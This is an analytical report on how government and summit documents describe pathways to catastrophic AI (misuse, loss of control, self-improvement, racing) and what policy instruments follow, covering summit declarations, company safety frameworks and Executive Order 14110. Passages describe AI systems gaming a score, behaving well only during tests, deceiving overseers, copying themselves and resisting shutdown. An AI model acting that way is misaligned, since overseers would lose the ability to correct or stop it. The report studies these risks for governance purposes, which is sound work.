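# How official documents describe pathways to catastrophic AI and what policies follow

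## Pathways, policy instruments and the documents that name them

Governments have published policy documents about artificial intelligence for about a decade, and many of them now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, the breakdown of essential services or something worse. Officials differ on how it would happen. Some write about people who use AI to do harm. Others write about AI systems that nobody can stop any more, AI that builds better AI, or companies and countries that cut corners for fear of falling behind. Each of these chains of causes is a pathway. A policy instrument is a concrete measure a government adopts, such as a test, a ban, a subsidy or a voluntary pledge.

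The pathway seems to matter a lot for the choice of instrument. Officials who fear that terrorists will use an AI model to design a virus will want to know who can use the model, and will want the firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Officials who fear that the model itself will escape its makers' control will want tests before release and a reliable way to switch it off. Customer checks do almost nothing about this second danger, which remains even if every customer is honest. In theory, the two fears call for different laws, but whether governments actually legislate this way depends on what exactly counts as a pathway and as an instrument.

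### Four pathways

A widely used division of the subject comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, written at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They sort the risks by source and suggest remedies for each:

- Malicious use, where the cause is intentional. They suggest better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.
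- An AI race, where the cause lies in the competitive environment. They suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.
- Organisational risks, where the cause is accidental. They suggest audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.
- Rogue AIs, where the cause is internal to the system. Here they mostly suggest research, since they regard the problem as more technical than the rest.

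Misuse, racing and loss of control closely match three of these sources. Organisational accidents do not need a separate pathway, because an accident inside a company mostly leads to catastrophe indirectly. For example, a thief may use a stolen model to cause harm, or a badly tested model may cause harm through its later actions. Self-improvement should be treated separately because it would call for rules about what happens inside a company before the company releases anything.

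Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. In the standard example, someone wants to release a dangerous virus but lacks the training to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skill and access to create new pathogens. An AI model that supplies expert guidance enlarges that group, and someone in it releases a pathogen that spreads faster than health authorities can respond. They note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a similar chain as a flowchart and marks where a government could interrupt it, either upstream by limiting what the AI tool can do or downstream by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. AI-assisted cyberattacks follow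 a similar pattern, except that the whole attack can take place on computers and the damage depends on the target.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It often starts with a badly chosen goal. Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system gets very good at scoring well on that measure. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it got a high score while crashing into other boats, catching fire and never finishing the race.

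That was harmless. The worry is about a system with a similarly skewed goal that can plan and act in the real world. Such a system would do worse at nearly any goal if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, for example by behaving well during testing or making backup copies of itself. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the argument to three premises that they call "plausible but not certain": people have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents; perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look good enough to deploy; and some of the imperfectly controlled agents will seek power over humans. The argument depends most on the third premise, and a government that rejects it has much less reason to legislate against this pathway.

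Catastrophe can also come slowly, without any single system misbehaving. In Chin's description, AI takes over more and more paid work, people can no longer earn a living, and they gradually lose their say over how society runs. Upstream measures are of little use here because nearly everyone wants capable AI. That leaves social policy, which rarely looks like AI safety law.

Self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A company hands its research to its current model, the model designs a better one, and the better one takes over the work. If each round is quicker than the last, the company could have a system far beyond human ability before its safety team has finished testing the previous one. Chin treats this as the sudden route to loss of control and proposes intervening early, with developers halting when their models approach dangerous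 levels of automated research. The account of how such a system would then cause a catastrophe is much vaguer. Chin illustrates it with a work of fiction, in which a superintelligent system makes bioweapons and drones, and observes that people who make this argument typically leave out the physical steps. This is a problem for legislators, who have to specify what a company must not do and at what point.

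Racing means competition that pushes companies or states to develop or deploy AI faster than they can make it safe. In a race between companies, one firm announces a model, and its rival brings its own launch forward and drops the tests that would have found a fault. A race between states can lead to war even if no AI system fails, because it raises tension between rival powers, and an unrelated incident can then set off a crisis that escalates. Chin places the remedies for this second pathway mostly in diplomacy, outside AI development.

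### Autonomy, and how pathways combine

Autonomy, an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, often appears in lists of dangers next to bioweapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes "advanced autonomous behavior threats" in such a list, according to Chin. Companies have a sensible reason to list autonomy, since they can test for it. But autonomy is an ability rather than a pathway, and an official who warns only that AI is becoming more autonomous has not said what would go wrong. Sudden loss of control requires a good deal of autonomy, because a system that can only answer questions cannot copy itself or resist shutdown. An agent that works alone for a week and stops when its owner tells it to, however, is still fully under control. Autonomy also contributes to the other pathways, since a criminal can leave an agent to run a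 cyberattack and a company can leave one to run experiments.

One pathway can also make another more likely. Racing is the clearest case, because apart from the route through war, it does harm mainly in this way. For example, a company under competitive pressure shortens its testing and releases a system with a hidden fault. In their second premise, Hendrycks and colleagues also give competition as one reason developers would deploy agents they do not fully control. These links make it harder to match measures to causes. If a government names both racing and loss of control and then requires tests before release, the tests address both concerns, and readers cannot tell from the text alone which one motivated the drafters.

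### What each kind of document can do

What counts as a policy document is a matter of judgement. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), date the first AI policy documents to 2016 and note that no central database of them exists. They assembled 49 from the European Union and the United States, including papers by think tanks and consultancies. Official documents are a narrower group, but their legal force varies widely.

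| Document | Who issues it | What it can do in law |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A government or ministry | Sets priorities and can direct the government's own departments; puts no duty on companies by itself |
| Declaration | Several states together | Usually records a political commitment that no court enforces |
| Statute | A legislature | Creates duties, penalties and agencies |
| Executive order | The US president | Directs federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress already gives |
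| Agency report | A public body | Supplies findings and advice; normally creates no duty |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Describes how to do something properly; stays voluntary until a law or contract requires it |

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union adopted at a summit in November 2023, belongs in the second row. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, which it could do only because of a 1950 statute, the Defense Production Act. A later president could revoke the order, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

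Even when a duty is in force, it may have less effect than its wording suggests. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines how American states govern their own use of AI. It does not address catastrophic AI, but its findings about documents apply here too. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but gives those people no enforceable right to the notice. The paper also cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

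The documents also differ in how specifically they identify causes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Chin contrasts it with an American framework that lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI but does not specify particular risks, and with a Chinese one that separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications.

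### Causal stories and the tools of government

The idea that a stated cause points towards a remedy is much older than AI policy. The political scientist Deborah Stone set it out in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). A causal story is an account of who or what caused a problem, and therefore of who is to blame and who should fix it. A government that attributes a flood to nature sends relief, while one that attributes it to a company's neglect of a dam inspects dams and sues the company.

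The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises Stone's four kinds of story. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly causes the harm. In an inadvertent one, well-meant action has bad side effects. In an accidental one, nobody is at fault. In a mechanical one, the harm comes through things that people "designed, programmed, or trained" and that have no will of their own. Misuse is an intentional story, with the attacker as the villain. Racing is mostly inadvertent, since each competitor may be acting reasonably. Loss of control is harder to classify. It looks mechanical because the system is a trained machine, but the fear is that the machine will behave as though it had a will. Blame then falls on the developer who trained it, and responsibility for the remedy presumably does too.

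For the remedies themselves, a useful inventory comes from Christopher Hood, whose scheme IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017) summarises for the International Public Policy Association. A government has four resources, and any policy combines them in some way:

- Information, which Hood calls nodality: the government sits at the centre of networks and can collect and spread knowledge. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, is an example.
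- Authority, the legal power to command or forbid. The European Union's AI Act uses it to put duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.
- Money, which Hood calls treasure. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for making computer chips, the hardware on which AI runs.
- Organisation, meaning the government's own staff, buildings and equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute employs researchers who test models themselves.

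Hood's *Tools of Government* (1983) also separates the tools governments use to act on the world from those they use to gather information. The distinction matters for AI because many AI measures are of the second kind. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, but preventing its release requires a separate rule.

### The prediction

If the choice of policy instruments depends on the pathway a document names, then documents that name misuse should lead to limits on access to models, screening of customers and DNA orders, and security against theft. Documents that name loss of control should lead to evaluations of how models behave, incident reporting and ways to shut models down. Documents that name self-improvement should lead to oversight of research inside companies, or to limits on that research. Documents that name racing should lead to agreements between competitors, but officials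 who think their country has to win the race can be expected to choose acceleration instead. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, took that view when he said that the United States "must win the AI race".

Some of these pairings are more informative than others. Evaluations are weak evidence of which pathway a government has in mind, because it might order them to find out whether a model helps terrorists or whether it deceives its developers. DNA screening makes little sense except against biological threats, most of which are misuse, and a limit on automated research is hard to explain without some worry about self-improvement. The racing prediction is the weakest because it allows for opposite outcomes. It is informative only if the drafters' description of the race, as a danger or as a contest to win, determines in advance which outcome to expect. The prediction as a whole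 fails if governments choose the same few instruments whatever pathway they name.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether explanations of a problem match the remedies. Shanahan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *One Health in the public mind*, asked Australians why viruses spill over from animals to humans and what to do about it. People whose explanation included the environment along with humans and animals were more likely to propose environmental solutions than people with human-centred explanations. This shows some link between causes and remedies, but in survey respondents' views, not in law. The history of American measles policy is evidence against such a link. According to *Measles, Media and Memory*, newspapers moved over the decades towards stories that blamed individuals for spreading misinformation, a kind of story Stone associated with conservatives, while vaccination policy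 became more liberal.

Even when a policy matches the pathway a document describes, the pathway may not have prompted the policy. *The influence of policy narratives on evidence-informed decision-making in health policy* (Bergstedt and Nedlund, 2026), a study of 132 Swedish government documents, notes that a problem can take shape in response to a solution already proposed. A ministry that has wanted a testing agency for years, for example, may start citing loss of control to justify one. Checking which came first helps a little, as do the rival explanations that political scientists offer for how governments choose their instruments.

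### What counts

Many sentences in official documents sound like warnings or promises but are neither, so the comparison needs a strict rule. A pathway counts as named only if the text states both a cause and a harm. "AI poses profound risks to humanity" doesn't qualify because it states no cause, and "AI systems are acting with less and less supervision" doesn't qualify because it states no harm. "Criminals could use AI to shut down hospitals" states both, so it names a pathway, in this case misuse. If a document names several pathways, each one counts.

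A passage counts as a policy instrument only if it requires someone to act or records their promise to act. A company's pledge to test its models before release counts, but a clause in which ministers "recognise the importance of" testing does not. Shanahan and colleagues use a template in which a villain causes a problem, a victim suffers, and a hero must carry out a solution. This template works well as a check, since a passage counts only if a reader can identify the hero and the solution from the text.

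Gaikwad and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a provision only when it creates a binding duty. That suits their subject, but here it would exclude nearly everything that states have agreed at summits and most of what companies have promised. This report therefore counts voluntary promises as instruments and records their legal status separately to distinguish them from laws.

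## What summit declarations name and what they commit states to

Governments have held four international summits on AI since 2023, and each ended with a joint text. The texts are easy to compare because the forum stayed the same while the danger under discussion changed. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England (November 2023) to the AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), the AI Action Summit in Paris (February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (February 2026). None of the texts is binding, so any measures in them are promises.

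### The Bletchley Declaration, passage by passage

The UK government published the first text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, in 2023. Its first three paragraphs cover the benefits of AI and its effects on daily life, and it does not mention catastrophe until the fourth. The table lists the relevant passages in order, using the rule that a pathway needs both a cause and a harm.

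| Passage | Coding |
|---|---|
| Concerns about fairness, privacy, bias and human rights | Harms of everyday use, well below catastrophe |
| "the capability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content" | A cause without a stated harm, so it does not count |
| "potential intentional misuse" | The cause in the misuse pathway |
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | The cause in the loss-of-control pathway |
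| "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Fields where either cause might do harm |
| "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | The harm, for both causes |
| "the acceleration of investment in technology" | A reason to study the risks urgently; without competition or harm, it is not racing |

The declaration names two pathways, because the paragraph pairs intentional misuse with deliberate harm and problems of control with unintentional harm. The causes and the harm are in separate sentences, so a coder who required both in the same sentence would find no pathway, but that requirement seems too strict. No passage mentions AI that builds better AI.

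The text gives no scenario for either pathway, such as someone making a virus or a system resisting its operators. "Issues of control" could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores instructions to a system that nobody can switch off. This vagueness probably helped 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, to agree.

The signatories were "especially concerned" about "such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and "such risks" covers both misuse and problems of control. They did not mention weapons. The wording fits a laboratory accident with an unreliable AI tool just as well as it fits the engineered viruses that someone who follows the debate will think of.

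The signatories committed to fairly little. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep up a global dialogue. They also set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", which means that each country writes its own. The passage on companies is not a commitment, because the signatories only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. It is the one place where the text connects a measure to a pathway, and it covers both pathways, since the aim of this openness is "to prevent misuse and issues of control". In Hood's terms, most of what the governments promised at Bletchley was a way of gathering information, which is useful whichever danger turns out to be real.

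The more concrete results came from outside the declaration. A British minister told the UK Parliament about two of them, a "State of the Science" report and a new AI Safety Institute to test models. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group met with the heads of AI companies to discuss testing. The group, which did not include China, consisted of ten countries and the European Union, according to *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's record of the session.

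### Seoul

The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. The Australian government published it with two related texts as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign it, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China left open the possibility of taking part in later summits. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals and wrote about a "broad range of risks", but they named no pathway to catastrophe.

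The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement that describes the pathways. On misuse, the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. On loss of control, they pointed to a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies itself and adjusts to new conditions without human permission.

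The ministers described these causes far more precisely than the Bletchley declaration did, but they described the harm more vaguely. They dropped the word "catastrophic" and wrote only of "severe risks". This matters little for weapons, because the harm a biological weapon does is well known. It matters more for evasion of oversight, because the ministers described what the system might do but not what would then happen to people. It takes a generous reading to say that their text names loss of control, because "severe risks" would have to count as a sufficient description of the harm.

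The scope also changed. The ministers' text does not mention cyberattacks or racing, and its weapons passage covers only non-state actors, so that passage would not apply to a government that used AI to make such weapons. "Adaptation" differs from self-improvement, because a system that adjusts itself to survive on a new server is not doing the research that leads to a more capable successor.

The Seoul summit was the only one to pair each danger with its own remedy. For weapons, the ministers cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. For evasion of oversight, they asked for safeguards such as "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". This pairing is what one would expect if the pathway determines the policy instrument. But neither passage counts as an instrument, because the ministers only "affirm the continuing importance" of the treaties and "acknowledge the necessity"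 of prevention.

The countries made more general promises. They planned to share evaluation datasets through their safety institutes and to work together on testing guidelines. They also planned to identify thresholds, which are levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards, and to define the model capabilities that could create such risks. They said they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Agreed thresholds would have given countries a shared standard for judging new models. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

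Companies promised more than governments did. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, initially had 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe its response if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

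That is the strongest promise from any of the four summits, but its text names no pathway. The companies referred to "severe risks" and to "foreseeable use and misuse" without saying what harm might follow. The UK government's press release gave an example, misuse by "bad actors". According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted before the summit. The governments seem to have asked more companies to use an existing instrument.

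### What became of the company commitments

More organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20, as the UK government recorded in February 2025 on its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Twelve of them have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Six had published nothing when METR compiled its list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are harder to classify because IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

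*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, which brings the total to eight of the 20 signatories. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from other countries, such as Mistral from France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

A published framework may also promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It checked each one for commitments matching 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from older industries. Nuclear engineers have had decades to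 write their procedures, while AI companies have had about two years. But the study also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could promise a good deal more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

The frameworks concentrate on dangers that the companies defined in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies can usually list their measures against misuse, but Stelling and colleagues found the planned safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research questions instead. The most likely reason is that these safeguards do not exist yet. Companies can already filter dangerous questions about viruses, but nobody has a reliable method for making sure that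 a very capable system accepts correction.

Companies have also softened the promise to halt development in their frameworks. Most write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and they often leave unclear who would decide. Several measure their own model's risk relative to what competitors have released. This allows racing, because each company can lower its standard when another does.

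The scores are limited because they cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. Another limit is that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier paper that supplied the standard. Even so, the finding that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments does not depend much on the exact scores. That finding matters more now that the European Union and California have written such frameworks into law.

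### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, names no catastrophic pathway. Its priorities include access to AI for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and they discussed AI's energy use, a first for these summits. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", mostly from false or misleading content. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but asked nothing further of the companies.

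Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. The American objection has to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Since Britain wanted more on at least some dangers while the United States wanted fewer rules, the refusals were neither a joint protest against the loss of safety from the agenda nor a joint rejection of safety.

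Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. When it came out, Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text has 90 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It is the most widely endorsed declaration in the series, with more than three times as many countries as at Bletchley.

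The declaration no longer describes any pathway to catastrophe. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in it. The closest passage is a section on "secure and trusted AI", in which the signatories observed that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They did not say who or what might threaten security, or what might happen if it failed.

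The declaration also contains almost no policy instruments, and signing it did not commit governments to any of the initiatives it mentions. These include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of AI applications that other countries can copy, a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, a network of scientific institutions, and guidelines on retraining workers. In nearly every case the signatories only "take note of" or "recognize" the initiative, and they describe most of the initiatives as voluntary. Some may prove valuable, and a library of benchmarks could help with safety testing.

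### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley took the opposite course from the declarations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, chairs it. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about:

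- Malicious use: scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on employment and on human autonomy, which here means people's ability to make their own informed choices.

The 2025 edition used the same three headings but covered more under them, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition covered only "emerging risks", which arise with the most capable models, and left the rest to other bodies such as a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The summits' own scientific report thus returned to roughly the concerns of Bletchley while the summits were widening their agenda.

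This scheme has headings that cover misuse and loss of control, but none for racing or self-improvement, although the text discusses both. Bengio and colleagues say competition makes every other risk harder to manage. They treat automated AI research as one reason capabilities might suddenly grow faster, and say it could speed up a loss of control. The scheme is a reasonable way to sort risks by how they do harm, but a government that uses the three headings as a checklist could easily overlook racing and self-improvement.

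The assessment of loss of control is cautious. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it concludes that current systems lack the abilities loss of control would require, but notes that models have become better at telling a test from real use. This is a problem for governments that rely on evaluations, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

The report describes many pathways but makes no policy recommendations, partly because its job is to summarise the science. More than 30 countries and international organisations also nominated members of its advisory panel, and those countries regulate AI very differently. The panel's published list includes China but not the United States. Experts from such countries can agree that a model helps novices with laboratory work far more easily than they can agree on whether to license the model.

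Incomplete evidence is another obstacle. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Research can show how large each danger is, but countries must still decide which mistake they would rather risk and how much benefit to give up for safety. Keeping AI agents out of power grids, for instance, would lower the risk but lose any benefits the agents would bring there.

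The report links some of the possible measures it describes to particular pathways. For loss of control, it mostly discusses research on making systems accept human oversight and on monitoring their reasoning for signs of bad intent. For lost jobs, it discusses slower deployment and AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. But its main chapter on managing risk covers measures that serve several purposes, such as evaluations, incident reporting and layers of technical safeguards, so even a careful account of the causes leaves governments with a lot of room to choose.

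### Whether the summits abandoned safety

Since the Paris summit, critics have complained that the summits gave up on safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called Paris a missed opportunity. The declarations largely support this criticism. Governments named two catastrophic pathways at Bletchley, described both more precisely in Seoul, and then named none in Paris or New Delhi. They also let the plan for shared thresholds lapse without explaining why in the later declarations.

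Defenders of the later summits reply that a wider membership needed a wider agenda. Most countries do not build frontier models, and they worry more about being left out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a speech that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ministers from these countries have good reason to ask first about computing power, electricity and training. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made a similar case in his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, tying AI safety to inclusion and to the strength of a country's institutions.

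This explains well why new subjects were added to the agenda, but much less well why old ones were dropped. The Bletchley Declaration already covered development and the digital divide alongside its warning about catastrophe. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were represented at Bletchley, and all five signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which mentions biological weapons and self-copying systems. In the same foreword, Vaishnaw also praised "dangerous capability thresholds" as a practical way to reduce serious failures. India's government evidently did not regard catastrophic risk as a distraction for rich countries, yet the declaration from its summit leaves it out.

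The need for consensus may explain more, because a text that 90 governments must all accept will tend to lose whatever any important one dislikes. A new American administration, much more hostile to regulation, had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. It rejected the Paris text, which mentioned human rights, gender equality and a global dialogue on governance, and accepted the New Delhi text, which favours voluntary measures led by industry and respect for national sovereignty. But the membership, the hosts and the American government all changed at around the same time, and four summits are too few to separate their effects. The thresholds may also be missing simply because the ministers in Seoul promised something nobody knew how to do. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to say at what point a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify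 mandatory safeguards.

There was also little to abandon, because the earlier declarations committed governments to little beyond research and further meetings, and companies only partly kept the Seoul commitments. Some of the work has continued outside the declarations, in the scientific report and in law. Britain now plans to seek agreement on human control of AI through its proposed Manchester Compact. It has linked the compact to its 2027 G20 presidency, EconoTimes reported in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The critics seem right about the declarations, but that doesn't mean the governments behind them stopped caring about safety.

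The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, lists two priorities: using AI for shared prosperity and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the summit would concentrate on international law and on building rules that all countries accept, according to *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, from the Indian news site BOOM. Albert Rösti, another member of the Swiss government, named the participation of developing countries as one of the summit's main questions, La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The official description uses the word "safe" again but does not yet specify the dangers it refers to.

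## Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

The summit declarations deal with misuse in a few lines. National governments have written much more about it. The United States has also acted on it, first through reporting requirements and DNA screening and then, in June 2026, by restricting access to two commercial AI models.

Official accounts of misuse usually describe a would-be attacker who gets a missing skill from an AI model. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covers most of this in one clause about models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The clause does not mention intent to do harm, but a later passage refers to "non-state actors" who want biological weapons.

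For cyberattacks, the order refers to models that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an intruder in. The attacker need not be a novice. A foreign intelligence service, for example, already has skilled hackers, and a model would let it attack many more targets with the same staff. Measures that keep amateurs away from a model may therefore do little to stop the most capable attackers.

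Governments can readily address misuse because they already have laws against it and people to enforce them. When President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, he could direct prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted crime under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The Department of Energy already knew about nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency (NSA) about hacking. Because the perpetrator is an outsider, officials and AI companies can also present themselves as allies. Addressing misuse doesn't require anyone to accept the disputed premise that an AI system might seek power for itself. These advantages make misuse easier to legislate about, but they are not evidence of whether it is the largest danger.

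### Executive Order 14110

The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model", after the older idea of technology with both civilian and military uses. Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

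- making it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use the four kinds of weapon;
- enabling powerful cyber operations against a wide range of targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two examples are misuse and the third is loss of control. All three count as named pathways because the definition connects each to a serious risk, though a "serious risk to security" could fall well short of catastrophe. The third is worded so loosely that either the model or its user could be doing the evading, though the model is the more natural reading.

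A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. This was sensible because users can sometimes get around safeguards with their prompts, and a thief who copies the model may be able to remove them.

The order mainly imposed reporting requirements. Under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department had to require companies developing such models to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the parameters, which are enough to run a copy) and how these were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners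 of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The reporting section gave the government no power to stop a release. A company that found its model could guide a novice to a biological weapon would have met its duty under the section by reporting that. The legal basis helps explain this limit. Biden invoked a statute about the supply of goods for national defence, so the order justified the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

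The order relied on a different statute for foreign customers of American cloud companies, one that gives the president economic powers in an emergency. The Commerce Department had to propose rules that would require cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks, and require foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. These checks would not have covered an American hacker who rented the same computers, because the declared emergency concerned attacks from abroad.

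### What the thresholds catch

A regulator cannot test a model before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation as an interim proxy for danger. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

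A cluster exactly at its threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would take 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs waste much of a cluster's capacity, and at 40 per cent efficiency it would take about 29 days. The same cluster would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) at full speed, or in about 42 minutes at 40 per cent efficiency.

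Another way to estimate the number of operations in a training run is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the reporting threshold. With twenty trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^26 and has to be reported, even though it may contain hardly more information about weapons than the first model.

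The threshold for biological models is presumably lower because their training is concentrated on biology. A general model trains mostly on text unrelated to pathogens, whereas biological design tools work directly with the molecules of living things. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could exploit these tools to design new pathogens or toxins.

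Developers now train many frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the order's general reporting threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that this was true of most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If the order were still in force with its original numbers, companies could leave many of the strongest models unreported. The threshold would still cover the largest training runs, but a developer with better methods could stay below it and produce a more dangerous model than a less efficient competitor above it.

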